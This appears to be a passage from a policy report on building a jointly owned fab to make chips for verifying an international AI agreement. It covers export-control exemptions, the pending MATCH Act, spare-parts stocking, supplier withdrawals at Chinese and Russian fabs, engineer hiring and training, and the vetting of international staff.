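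The plants never had to stop, which is encouraging. But the approval with no end date lasted little more than two years, even though the companies came from two friendly countries and had invested billions of dollars, and its replacement had to be renewed every year. A joint fab in China would have a weaker political position than Samsung. It would also need to be free to replace old machines with newer ones, which BIS might regard as an upgrade.

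An exemption in the export rules would cover more and not depend on a particular site. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains several such exemptions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can receive many US goods and software for its safeguards work and take them to any country, provided it keeps control of them and returns them to its offices when it no longer needs them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, has a similar exemption that also covers know-how for maintaining equipment and training inspectors.

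China belongs to both organizations, so an organization with a rival as a member can still get an exemption if the rules name it. But it can't use the general exemption for friendly governments, which excludes any civil organization with even one member outside the approved group. The text gives the United Nations and the World Bank as examples of excluded organizations.

The named exemptions are a useful model, but they are for inspection work. The IAEA's exemption does not cover know-how or certain encryption products. A fab would need machines, recipes and spare parts, and it would send encryption chips to every member, so BIS would have to write a much broader exemption. The exemption for the International Space Station is a closer model in one respect, because it supports a joint project with Russia, but it covers only certain station equipment needed at short notice.

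An existing exemption lets US suppliers export for an American government programme with an international organization, if the programme has a basis in law and the president can control it by other means. The agreement has to be in force, the head of the responsible agency (or a delegate) has to authorize the items and recipients in writing, and the supplier needs a contract with a US agency. The United States could use this exemption to contribute an etcher or an implanter as part of its membership dues. But the exemption can't override the rule on Chinese supercomputers, so it wouldn't solve the problem of delivering the chips.

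BIS could remove an exemption as easily as it created one. When it last extended the suspension of the ownership rule, it gave no prior notice and took no public comment, as US export law allows. It can also take away a supplier's right to use an exemption (eCFR).

A treaty clause could bind every supplier state, including the Netherlands, Japan and China, much as it would bind the government of the company that licensed the process. Each state would approve exports of an agreed list of machines, parts, materials and know-how, and promise to change any national rule that blocked them. New items could be approved automatically after 60 days unless a government objected and gave its reasons.

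| Arrangement | What it covers | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licences | Named goods from one supplier | The government that issued each licence |
| Standing approval | Eligible US goods for one fab | BIS and the agencies that review approvals with it |
| Exemption in US rules | US goods for the organization's official work | BIS, through a new rule |
| US government programme | Goods that an agency authorizes in writing | The agency, the president or Congress |
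| Treaty clause | Goods and know-how from every supplier state | Any supplier state, for its own goods, by withdrawing or breaking the treaty |

A treaty wouldn't guarantee supply, even without a national-security exception, because a later act of Congress can override a treaty in American law. But a government that cut off the fab would break a promise to all the members, including its allies, and the others could respond under the AI agreement. These consequences would be much more serious than those BIS faced for withdrawing Samsung's approval.

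The parties could further protect the fab by delaying any AI limits that depend on the chips until the fab has its machines, a first stock of parts and a readable copy of the recipe. Licences matter most before delivery, because a government can't easily take back a scanner already installed in another country. Later restrictions, such as the service bans in the proposed MATCH Act, could still stop spare parts, software updates and visits from the makers' engineers.

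## Keeping the equipment running if suppliers withdraw

Plasma, corrosive gases and high voltages wear out chipmaking machines, so a fab depends on its suppliers long after delivery. If they withdrew, the fab could replace only some kinds of support itself.

### What a machine needs

| Need | Example | Could the fab manage alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled service | Cleaning an etching chamber, recalibrating a scanner | Mostly, but a scanner's optics need the maker's tools |
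| Consumables | Polishing pads, lamps, seals, quartz rings | Yes, with a second supplier |
| Replacement parts | Power supplies, robot arms, laser chambers, circuit boards | It could fit most of them but make few |
| Software keys | Licence files, service passwords | Only if it gets permanent keys at purchase |
| Remote diagnosis | The maker's experts reading a machine's error logs | Partly, as its staff gain experience |
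| The maker's engineers | Tracing a fault that the manual doesn't cover | Partly, after long training |

Technicians in ordinary fabs already do much of the routine maintenance, and independent companies make copies of many of the simpler parts. The parts that are difficult to replace are those that only one company makes, such as a scanner's lens or a custom circuit board. Software can also disable a machine that is mechanically sound. Some machines accept a new part only after a service engineer enters a password, so the organization should get all the passwords before it pays for the machines.

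The fab's small output would reduce wear. If the KrF scanner works 75 hours a month and its laser fires 4,000 pulses a second for half that time, the laser fires about 6.5 billion pulses a year. A laser chamber good for 20 billion pulses (an illustrative figure) would then last about three years. At 600 hours a month, it would last less than five months. But seals, batteries and some electronics age even in an idle machine.

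### Three cases of lost support

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, was about to start making memory chips in 2018. The US government accused it of stealing technology from the American company Micron and put it on the Entity List at the end of October. Within days, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA recalled their engineers from the fab. UMC, the Taiwanese foundry supplying the process, also suspended its work. Jinhua had to abandon its plans for mass production, and by early 2019 the fab had largely stopped.

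A US judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. Later that year the trade press reported that Jinhua was selling an older type of memory chip, about six years after the original launch date. Losing UMC probably did as much damage as losing the toolmakers, because Jinhua had neither a finished process nor a fully installed line.

YMTC, a memory maker in Wuhan, already had a working fab when the United States restricted support for advanced Chinese chipmaking in October 2022. American toolmakers withdrew their staff within about a week. YMTC reportedly cut a tenth of its workforce in early 2023 and delayed an expansion, although a slump in memory prices was hurting its competitors too. It kept producing, bought more Chinese machines, and was selling a new generation of memory by 2025.

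SMIC, the Chinese foundry, also lost American support at its most advanced fabs, but was making 7 nm processors for a Huawei phone in 2023. Neither company lost all support, because ASML could still service many of its scanners with non-American staff. The post-2022 cases are therefore evidence about partial withdrawal.

Russian fabs came closer to a complete withdrawal of suppliers. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and Taiwan all restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and parts to Russia. Mikron, which had installed its licensed processes years earlier, kept producing chips. Journalists have since traced parts for older ASML scanners to Russian buyers through dealers in China. In 2025, developers in Zelenograd and the Belarusian company Planar completed a stepper that resolves 350 nm lines, which is enough only for the coarser layers of a 130 nm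 chip.

Mikron doesn't publish figures showing how much its yield or output suffered, but its survival suggests that an established line on a mature node can run for years on indirect supplies. An international organization could hardly smuggle parts, so it would have to buy more in advance. Jinhua's experience suggests that the most dangerous time to lose support is during installation.

### The MATCH Act

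The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, could make such withdrawals more common. It would press allies to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to do so. After that, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their machines.

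By early December the bill was close to passing. In July, Beijing had denounced a move to put it into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

Scott's approval was the last one needed to include it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the service rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but wouldn't face an outright ban. Congressional leaders expected to release the combined defence bill within days.

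Two earlier texts differ on whether service licences would be refused. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, includes a policy of refusing them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) requires a licence for servicing but sets no policy of refusal. Both define servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on maintenance.

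The House text has a minimum list of restricted machines. For lithography, the list combines the advanced and middle US categories and drops the middle category's alignment condition, so it appears to cover every immersion scanner. The list does not include the i-line steppers, KrF scanners and dry ArF scanners that a verification fab might use.

The bill's minimum list leaves out older machines, but US agencies would review the list every year and could add any machine that China doesn't produce in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The Senate text sets that volume at 75% of demand from the countries of concern. Yole estimates that Chinese lithography machines had under 5% of the Chinese market in 2025, so the agencies could add even an old type of scanner.

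These countrywide limits apply to machines in China and a few other countries. Both texts also restrict particular fabs, almost regardless of the type of machine. At a covered fab in China, servicing a 30-year-old stepper could need the same permission as servicing an immersion scanner. The House text covers fabs in China that make advanced chips, restricted facilities of companies such as SMIC and YMTC, and the facilities of Chinese toolmakers.

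The Senate text goes further and covers any fab whose owner or operator has a technology-transfer, joint-development or similar agreement with one of the named Chinese companies or any Chinese toolmaker. An ordinary purchase from SMEE might not count, but a contract to share SMEE's repair know-how probably would. The text also covers fabs "in common ownership or control" with SMIC. The Chinese state indirectly owns part of SMIC, so a US agency could argue that China's share in the organization brings the joint fab under the rule.

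| Joint fab making 130 nm chips | House committee text | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| In Switzerland, with no agreements with the covered Chinese companies | Outside | Outside, unless China's share counts as common ownership |
| In Switzerland, with a technology-transfer agreement with SMEE | Probably outside | Allied suppliers barred from sending parts |
| In China, run by the organization | Older machines outside unless a review adds them | The same, but with service licences refused if a review adds them |
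| In China, run by SMIC | Probably a service licence for every machine | Service licences refused for every machine |

Both texts exempt existing fabs in China whose owners are headquartered elsewhere, which would protect Samsung's plants but not a new joint fab. A president couldn't simply cancel the controls once they were law, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out, but Reiners (2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*) expects the White House to keep some discretion over enforcement. The House text would expire after five years. If the final law resembles either version, the safest course would be for Congress to exempt the joint fab by name when it approves the AI agreement.

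### Would a service ban work?

Supporters of a ban on servicing argue that stopping new sales isn't enough because China already has so many machines. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, puts the number China relies on for advanced chips at 343. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole*, write that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's own engineers. They warn that China could keep its machines running indefinitely if that maintenance continues. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says allied companies provide services that American companies are barred from providing. A Chinese trade site cited by TrendForce expects the bill's limits on maintenance to make its impact more severe than a sales ban alone.

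According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Chiu, however, argues that foreign servicing speeds up China's progress in lithography, which is plausible because servicing often includes training local engineers.

China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the American export controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a Chinese roadmap that called for domestic companies to supply half of all 90–32 nm equipment before 2020. They missed that target by years. After the controls, the Chinese-made share of machines installed in Chinese fabs rose from 25% to 35% in a single year. Subsidies may explain some of the rise, but a fab also has much more reason to try an unproven machine when it could lose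 its usual supplier.

Dassen is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, though a ban could still set back advanced production for several years. For a 130 nm fab, much of this speed-up has already happened. A service ban would also encourage Chinese companies to make parts for foreign machines, which the joint fab could buy if its other members allowed it.

### How many spare parts to buy

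Suppose a part fails twice a year on average and supply stops for three years. The expected number of failures, *λ*, is then 2 × 3 = 6. If failures are random and independent, the chance that *s* spares will be enough is given by the Poisson formula

$$P(X \le s) = \sum_{k=0}^{s} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Six spares would be enough only 61% of the time, while ten would be enough about 96% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the failure rate, which a new fab wouldn't know well. If the part actually failed three times a year, ten spares would be enough only 71% of the time.

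A whole line needs a larger margin of spares for each part, because a shortage of any one part can stop production. We assume the 34 machines contain 340 kinds of critical part, about ten per machine. The failure rates and prices in the table are illustrative.

| How often each kind of part fails | Kinds of part | Spares per kind for about 96% confidence or better in each | Spares per kind for 96% confidence in the whole line | Price of one part | Cost of the larger stock |
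|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 40 | 10 | 15 | $5,000 | $3 million |
| Once in 2 years | 100 | 4 | 7 | $20,000 | $14 million |
| Once in 20 years | 200 | 1 | 3 | $50,000 | $30 million |
| Total | 340 | 1,000 parts | 1,900 parts | | $47 million |

The smaller stock would cost $20 million and give the fab less than a 1% chance of getting through three years without running out of anything, even though it looks generous for the roughly 420 failures the fab should expect in that time. The larger stock would raise that chance to 96% and cost a little over twice as much.

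Nearly two-thirds of the money is spent on parts that seldom fail. The organization could save some of it by buying an old machine of the same model and taking parts from it as needed. The old machine would also supply parts nobody had thought to list.

Repairing parts in-house also reduces the number of spares the fab has to stock. If technicians could repair half of the failed parts in the first example, the fab would need only three new ones on average, and six spares would give 97% confidence of not running out.

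The formula doesn't cover failures with a common cause. A power surge could destroy the same circuit board in several machines, and a bad batch of seals could fail all at once. The fab should buy important parts in more than one batch and replace seals and batteries before they expire.

Buying spare parts early also improves security, because inspectors could spend months X-raying circuit boards and comparing them with one another. If the fab waited until a scanner broke, its staff would be tempted to install whatever a dealer could send.

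### Comparing the protections

The cheapest protection is to make extra chips before suppliers withdraw. If members need three million replacement chips a year, a three-year reserve would be nine million. For 25 mm² chips, that means about 8,100 extra wafers, which the fab could make in 11 months at 750 wafers a month. At $300 a wafer, the materials would cost $2.4 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the parts.

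| Protection | What it does well | Where it fails | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of finished chips | Keeps deliveries going even if every machine stops | The design has to change, or demand grows | $2.4 million for three years |
| Spare parts | Allows repairs within days | A part outside the stock breaks | $47 million for three years |
| Duplicate machines | Keep the line running during a long repair | Both machines need the same missing part or software key | $390 million for the whole line; $15.5 million for an SMEE scanner |
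| Independent service firms | Know many older machines well | Their own governments stop them too | Charged by the job |
| In-house repair | Needs no outside permission for each job | Staff leave, or a part is beyond repair | Mostly salaries and test equipment |
| Escrowed manuals and software | Let staff diagnose faults and have parts copied | The files are incomplete or out of date | Negotiated with each maker |
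| Treaty guarantee of service | Covers unexpected faults and new parts | A government breaks its promise | Little beyond normal service fees |

The chip reserve and the spare parts stock protect against different problems, and together they cost about a tenth as much as a $500 million fab. Duplicating the whole line would be much harder to justify than buying a second scanner from the other bloc.

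Independent firms could realistically maintain 200 mm machines, since many already refurbish and repair them for commercial fabs. But each visit would bring another outsider close to the wafers. Inspectors could require the firm to repair parts in a separate workshop and test them before they went back into a machine.

Escrow is more difficult for machines than for a process recipe. Toolmakers guard their source code and part drawings closely, and a neutral custodian would need deposits from about 20 of them. The organization could start with the items it needs most, which are full service manuals, diagnostic software, and keys that never expire. It should then test the deposit by having its own staff dismantle and recalibrate one machine using only the deposited materials. A toolmaker may be more willing to deposit these materials for a model it no longer sells.

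A treaty guarantee should include a notice period, because American companies left both Jinhua and YMTC within days. Twelve months' notice would let the fab buy more parts, finish repairs that need the maker's engineers, and add to its reserve of chips. The guarantee should also cover parts in transit and machines away for repair, which a government could otherwise seize.

All of these preparations need people who know the machines. Technicians can learn how to replace a laser chamber from a manual, but they learn to recognise a failing one by working on several. The organization should recruit some engineers who have serviced the same models for the manufacturers, and have them train the fab's own staff while the suppliers are still willing to help.

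## Finding and hiring the engineers

A fab making verification chips would need roughly 230 people, about 100 of them engineers. That is a small staff for a fab, but many of the jobs are so specialised that only a few people would do each one.

### Jobs and headcount

Fabs normally run day and night. Keeping one post staffed for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about five people, if each works 1,800 hours (40 hours a week for 45 weeks, allowing for leave, illness and training).

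No company publishes staffing figures for a line this small, so the numbers of posts in the table are rough estimates based on 34 kinds of machine and 750 wafers a month.

| Job | What it involves | Day posts | Round-the-clock posts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process integration | Making the steps of the recipe work together | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Lithography | Exposure, focus and alignment | 6 | 0 | 6 |
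| Etching and stripping | Cutting patterns and removing resist | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Deposition, furnaces, polishing, cleaning | Growing, adding and levelling films | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Implantation | Dopant doses and energies | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shift engineering | Handling process faults at any hour | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Equipment maintenance | Servicing and repairing machines | 12 | 6 | 42 |
| Yield, measurement, reliability | Tracing defects and running lifetime tests | 15 | 0 | 15 |
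| Mask data and device models | Checking mask files and updating the design kit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Electrical test | Testing chips and loading signing keys | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Information security and factory software | Protecting recipes, designs and machine computers | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Machine operation | Moving wafers and starting each step | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Buildings, gases, water, guards | Keeping the clean room safe and running | 6 | 5 | 31 |
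| Management and administration | Purchasing, licensing, pay | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 114 | 23 | 229 |

Engineers would fill 98 of these jobs, or 43%. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports a similar share in American fabs, where scientists and engineers make up 39% of the workforce.

Staffing at existing fabs depends little on output. The Austin fab had about 1,000 employees and could process 33,000 wafers a month. At the same ratio, a verification fab would have 23 people, too few to staff even five posts around the clock. SkyWater, which does a lot of small-volume work, had 702 employees at the end of 2024, before it bought the Austin fab, but they also ran a packaging site in Florida and developed processes for customers. The German institute IHP runs its 1,500 m² clean room around the clock with a total staff of roughly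 350, many of them researchers. A verification fab might need 150 to 300 people.

The fab could manage with fewer staff by closing the production line at night and at weekends. Two shifts on weekdays take about 2.3 people per post instead of the five needed to run around the clock, which would save about 45 operators, technicians and shift engineers. The machines have enough spare capacity for this, but a full run of wafers could take up to twice as long. The delay would matter most during the trial lots, when engineers are waiting for results. It would be better to start with round-the-clock shifts and cut them back once the process is stable.

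### Where the experienced people are

The organization could find most of its technicians and operators near the fab. Karsten and Koslosky write that American fabs hire almost all their technicians locally, and that about a third of fab jobs require no more than a high-school diploma or a two-year degree.

Engineers are harder to find. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) argues that new American fabs need experienced people from Taiwan and South Korea, because much of what they know can be learned only by working with them. The paper is mainly about advanced chips, and engineers who know 130 nm processes also work in mainland China, Japan, Germany, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia. According to CSET, about 40% of highly skilled chip workers in the United States were born abroad, most often in India and then China.

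Competition for engineers is strong. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* cites a projection that the American chip industry will need more than 104,000 additional engineers between 2026 and 2030. A verification fab needs only about 100, so a general shortage needn't stop it. The greater danger is losing particular people. If one of three implantation engineers leaves, the fab loses a third of its expertise in the step where an attacker would insert a dopant Trojan.

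A verification fab could hire a team that already works together from a fab that is closing or shrinking. Staff at the Newport fab in Wales had an average of fifteen years' experience in the industry, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Branching out from silicon*. Newport announced 100 redundancies during the dispute over its Chinese-owned parent (SemiMedia's *Newport Wafer Fab cuts 100 jobs* (2023)). A cut of that size could supply many of a verification fab's experienced staff, if the organization were ready to hire at the time.

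### Training in another fab

TSMC's fab in Arizona is the best-documented case of training a new workforce abroad. It first planned to combine 300 existing employees with about 300 recruits and train them in Taiwan for a year, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC hiring for Arizona wafer fab*. TSMC chose mostly recent graduates, because nobody in Arizona had worked with its technology (ABC15's *Majority of hires for Taiwan Semiconductor's forthcoming Phoenix fab*).

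American engineers hired for TSMC's Arizona fab began arriving at a TSMC fab in Tainan in April 2021 to train for 12 to 18 months, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). TSMC later had over 500 Arizona employees training in Taiwan, according to a company statement quoted in Nenni's *TSMC has 500+ Engineers for AZ Fabs*.

This wasn't enough to keep the project on schedule. In 2023 TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who could install the machines, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production actually began in late 2024, when about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC still needed veterans to start a fab, although graduates with 18 months' training could evidently help to run it.

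Technicians can learn much of their work on site. A TSMC job advertisement (2025) mentions two to four months of initial training. TSMC's technician apprenticeships take 18 to 24 months, according to the Taipei Times. Engineers new to the chip industry typically need one to two years of extra training, according to a US government survey cited by Karsten and Koslosky.

If half of the verification fab's engineers were new to the industry, about 50 people would need such training. Training them for 18 months each would cost about $11 million, or about 2% of the cost of a $500 million fab, assuming an illustrative $150,000 per person per year for pay, housing and the host's fees. The organization would have to hire them about two years before the first trial lots.

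The trainees can go to different places. Process engineers will run the licensor's recipe, so they need to learn in its fab, as Tata's and Rapidus's did. Maintenance engineers can train in any fab with the same machines. A Chinese engineer could learn to service a KrF scanner in Shanghai, for example, even if a Taiwanese or American licensor couldn't admit them.

### American rules on sharing know-how

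US export rules restrict what an employer may tell its staff, but not whom it may hire. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled know-how to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became British therefore counts as British. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents.

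An American employer needs a licence to share know-how with a foreign worker only if it would need one to send the same know-how to the worker's country. A 130 nm recipe can normally go to China without a licence, so an American fab could normally teach it to a Chinese trainee. But small American foundries often make military chips under stricter rules, and letting a trainee see equipment can count as sharing controlled know-how if the equipment's appearance reveals it. The fab would have to keep trainees away from the military work.

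If a licence is necessary, each application can cover only one person and must include a CV that explains every gap in education or employment. The employer usually has to report on the person's status every year.

A similar rule applies to American know-how outside the United States. If a joint fab in Switzerland shares it with a Chinese employee, this can count as a re-export to China. BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports* exempts know-how that could go to China without a licence. This exemption would cover the 130 nm recipe, but not know-how for an advanced scanner, and probably not know-how for the microscopes that inspectors might use to image whole chips.

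The fab could share controlled know-how under another exemption, which requires the recipient to be a regular employee, hired for at least a year. The fab must also screen employees for "substantive contacts" with China and other countries under a US arms embargo. These include regularly travelling there, keeping a home there or drawing a salary from there. BIS presumes that someone with such contacts might pass the know-how on, so an engineer on loan from a Chinese company would almost certainly fail the screening. A Swiss government security clearance could replace the screening, if Switzerland were willing to grant one.

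### The US-person rule

Another American rule restricts people regardless of the know-how they use. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires US persons to get a licence before they deliver or service equipment at certain Chinese fabs, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. US persons include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live.

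The chipmaking part of the rule applies only to fabs in China or another listed country whose owner, or the owner's parent company, has its headquarters in one of those countries. It covers such a fab if it makes advanced chips or if the American doesn't know what it makes. Americans also need a licence to ship certain advanced chipmaking machines to those countries, whoever will use them. A 130 nm fab in Switzerland is outside both restrictions. Even a joint fab in Shanghai should be outside them if it orders none of those machines and the organization has its headquarters outside the listed countries, though BIS would need to confirm how the wording applies to an owner that isn't a company.

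The rule also has an older part on military intelligence, which applies at every process node. Americans need a licence for any job they know may benefit a Chinese military-intelligence body, and BIS refuses these licences by default. If China installed verification chips in such a body's data centres, an American engineer who helped make them could be breaking the law.

An exclusion covers US government employees and the contractors supporting them when they are on official duties for a programme authorised by law. The United States could therefore lend engineers who stayed on its payroll, but the exclusion wouldn't cover Americans the organization hired directly. It would be simpler for BIS to exempt the fab's staff by name when the United States joins the agreement.

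### Limits in other countries

Taiwan's National Security Act punishes people who pass "national core key technologies" to China or other foreign powers, with prison terms of up to 12 years. For chipmaking, the list of these technologies covers processes of 14 nm and below. Taiwan also prosecutes Chinese companies that recruit engineers there without permission, often through front companies, whatever kind of chip work the engineers do. The organization should therefore do its own recruiting in Taiwan and not leave it to a Chinese member's foundry.

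South Korea's list of protected technologies is broader. It includes foundry processes of 30 nm and below, so it would cover the process for a 28 nm verification chip but not a 130 nm one. Chipmakers can also have key specialists sign contracts that limit moves to foreign competitors. In both places, ordinary trade-secret law still protects an employer's 130 nm recipe, so an engineer can take general experience to a new job but not a former employer's settings.

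Japan treats sharing controlled know-how with someone in the country as an export if that person is under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government provides a quarter or more of their income. EU law has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. The Netherlands has been preparing a law to screen researchers from outside the EU who would work on sensitive technology, but the law is aimed at universities and research institutes.

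China's limits are the hardest to predict, because many aren't published. State-owned companies often keep employees' passports and approve each trip, and the law allows exit bans on national-security grounds. In 2025, Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its factories in India. Press reports linked this to pressure from Beijing to keep manufacturing skills at home. Phone assembly isn't an advanced technology, so choosing a mature chip process would do little to protect the fab from this kind of restriction.

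| Restriction | Does it reach 130 nm work? | Does it reach a jointly owned fab? |
|---|---|---|
| US deemed exports and re-exports | Rarely, for the recipe itself | Yes, for controlled American know-how |
| US-person rule, chipmaking | Only for shipping certain advanced machines to China, if the staff know the fab makes no advanced chips | Probably only for those machines, if the headquarters are outside China |
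| US-person rule, military intelligence | Yes | Yes, if staff know who will benefit |
| Taiwan's core technology list | No | Yes, for 14 nm and below, if Taiwan treats the organization as foreign |
| Taiwan's limits on Chinese recruiters | Yes | Only if a Chinese company recruits for it |
| South Korea's protected technologies | No, but they include 28 nm | Yes, if the know-how goes abroad |
| Japan's rule on foreign influence | Rarely | Yes, for controlled know-how shared in Japan |
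| Planned Dutch screening | Unlikely | Only through a partner institute |
| Chinese travel and employment limits | Yes, case by case | Yes, unless Beijing agrees otherwise |

A mature node thus avoids most of the written rules. The main restrictions that remain depend on the employer, the end user or a government's discretion, and governments that joined the agreement could lift them for the fab's staff.

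### What the organization would have to pay

The United Nations sets professional salaries by the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations. Pay must be high enough to attract citizens of the country with the best-paid national civil service, and the UN uses the US federal service as this benchmark. Net pay for UN staff in New York should be 10–20% above that of comparable American officials in Washington. Staff elsewhere receive the same base salary plus an adjustment for the local cost of living.

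The IAEA uses this system, and in 2023 it advertised jobs in Vienna at grade P-4, which normally requires at least seven years' experience. The starting salary was about $77,000, plus an adjustment of about $34,000. The total of about $111,000 is free of national income tax for most staff. An American process engineer earning an illustrative $150,000 before tax would take home roughly the same.

The offer would appeal to most engineers from mature-node fabs in China, India or Malaysia, where pay is much lower. It would not compete with pay at the companies profiting most from the AI boom. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, agreed in 2025 to give employees a tenth of its operating profit on top of their salaries. For that year, the bonus came to more than 100 million won (about $70,000) each.

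The organization could afford to pay engineers more than the UN does. Raising the net pay of all 98 engineers by 30% from $111,000 would cost about $3.3 million a year, or 33 cents a chip at ten million chips a year. To do this, the organization could set its own pay scale, as the European physics laboratory CERN does. For technicians and operators, the UN already bases pay on what the best local employers offer, which should be enough in most places.

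Engineers leave for reasons besides money. Karsten and Koslosky point to repeated rounds of hiring and layoffs, and to a lack of promotion for technical experts who don't want to become managers. Guaranteed orders would let a verification fab offer steadier work. But it would have few senior posts, and its unchanging process could bore ambitious engineers, so the fab should promote specialists without making them managers.

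### Fixed terms, secondment and permanent posts

Many international organizations limit how long staff can stay, and the IAEA and the OPCW normally limit professional staff to about seven years. In a verification fab, a seven-year limit would force about 14 of the 98 engineers to leave each year. If their replacements needed one to two years of training, between 14 and 28 engineers would be in training at any time. The fab should exempt its process and maintenance engineers from any such limit, or at least let them renew their contracts.

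Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee for a fixed term, is a better way to get experienced people quickly. An engineer with a job to return to risks less by joining a new organization, and might accept two or three years abroad but not a permanent move. But secondees take their knowledge of the production line home. If someone needs six months to learn its peculiarities, a two-year secondment provides only 18 months of full work.

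Secondees are therefore most useful for installing machines and running the trial lots, which is when the Arizona fab needed its veterans from Taiwan. Each should work alongside the permanent engineer who will take over the job, and the two should overlap for a few months after production starts.

Training recruits from scratch takes longer but gives the fab people who know its own line and may stay. The fab also risks paying to train engineers who then leave for other companies. An analyst discussing India's SCL told DIGITIMES that newly trained engineers should commit to stay for a set time, so that public money doesn't train people for private fabs. A verification fab could require three years' service after training and have engineers who leave early repay part of the cost. A competitor could easily cover that sum to hire a good engineer, so the fab should also train at least two people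 for every job that only one or two can do.

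## Making the workforce acceptable to every party

Skilled engineers are of little use to the fab if a member government suspects them of working for a rival. The organization can choose staff whom every party accepts, and it can arrange the work so that the parties don't have to trust any one person or nationality. International organizations have chosen staff for decades, and their record suggests that the fab shouldn't rely on staff selection alone.

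### The duties of international staff

The usual model is *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 100, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, competence and integrity come first in hiring, but the UN must also try to recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible.

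The UN gives each member a target range for its share of certain professional posts. It bases the range 55% on budget contributions, 40% on membership itself and 5% on population. The fab could allocate its engineering posts by ownership alone. If the United States and China each held 40% of the organization and other states held 20%, their shares of the 98 engineers would be 39, 39 and 20.

Targets like these work better for the whole workforce than for individual teams. For example, the fab would have only three implantation engineers. If the Chinese one resigned, a strict quota for the team would leave the job empty until another Chinese specialist applied.

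Independence is hardest for staff on secondment, who expect to return to their government or company. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States. His supervisors wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire that December. The International Court of Justice reviewed the case in 1987 and found no breach of the UN Charter. According to the textbook chapter *The Secretariat of the United Nations*, the court held that competence is normally the most important consideration in hiring but not the only one. Other secondees could reasonably conclude that their jobs depended on staying on good terms with their governments.

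Governments also have power over citizens who aren't on loan. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, during a visit home. The fab could reduce this power by paying all its staff itself, banning outside payments, and getting the host country to offer residence to anyone who can't safely go home. Permanent employees should take over the sensitive jobs from secondees before the fab makes chips for use.

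### The right to refuse a named person

When the IAEA wants to send a new inspector to a country, it gives the government the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The government has 30 days to reply, as it did under *The Agency's Inspectors*, a set of IAEA rules from about 1960. The government can later withdraw its acceptance, and the IAEA must then immediately end the inspector's assignment to that country. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its board.

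The OPCW's procedure, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, makes obstruction a little harder.

| | IAEA, standard agreement | OPCW | Possible rule for the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to refuse a new person | 30 days | 30 days after confirming receipt of the list | 30 days |
| If the government doesn't reply | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| When a later objection takes effect | Immediately | After 30 days | Sensitive access stops immediately; the person keeps a job |
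| Reasons for refusing | Optional | Optional | Required, in confidence |
| Main limit | The board can review repeated refusals | No removals from a team once the government has notice of an inspection; the Executive Council can review refusals | A panel from all blocs decides within 60 days |

Iran did a lot of damage to IAEA inspections in September 2023 by withdrawing its acceptance of several inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the agency's head, Grossi (2023), wrote that this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran, including enrichment experts. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the rules allowed it.

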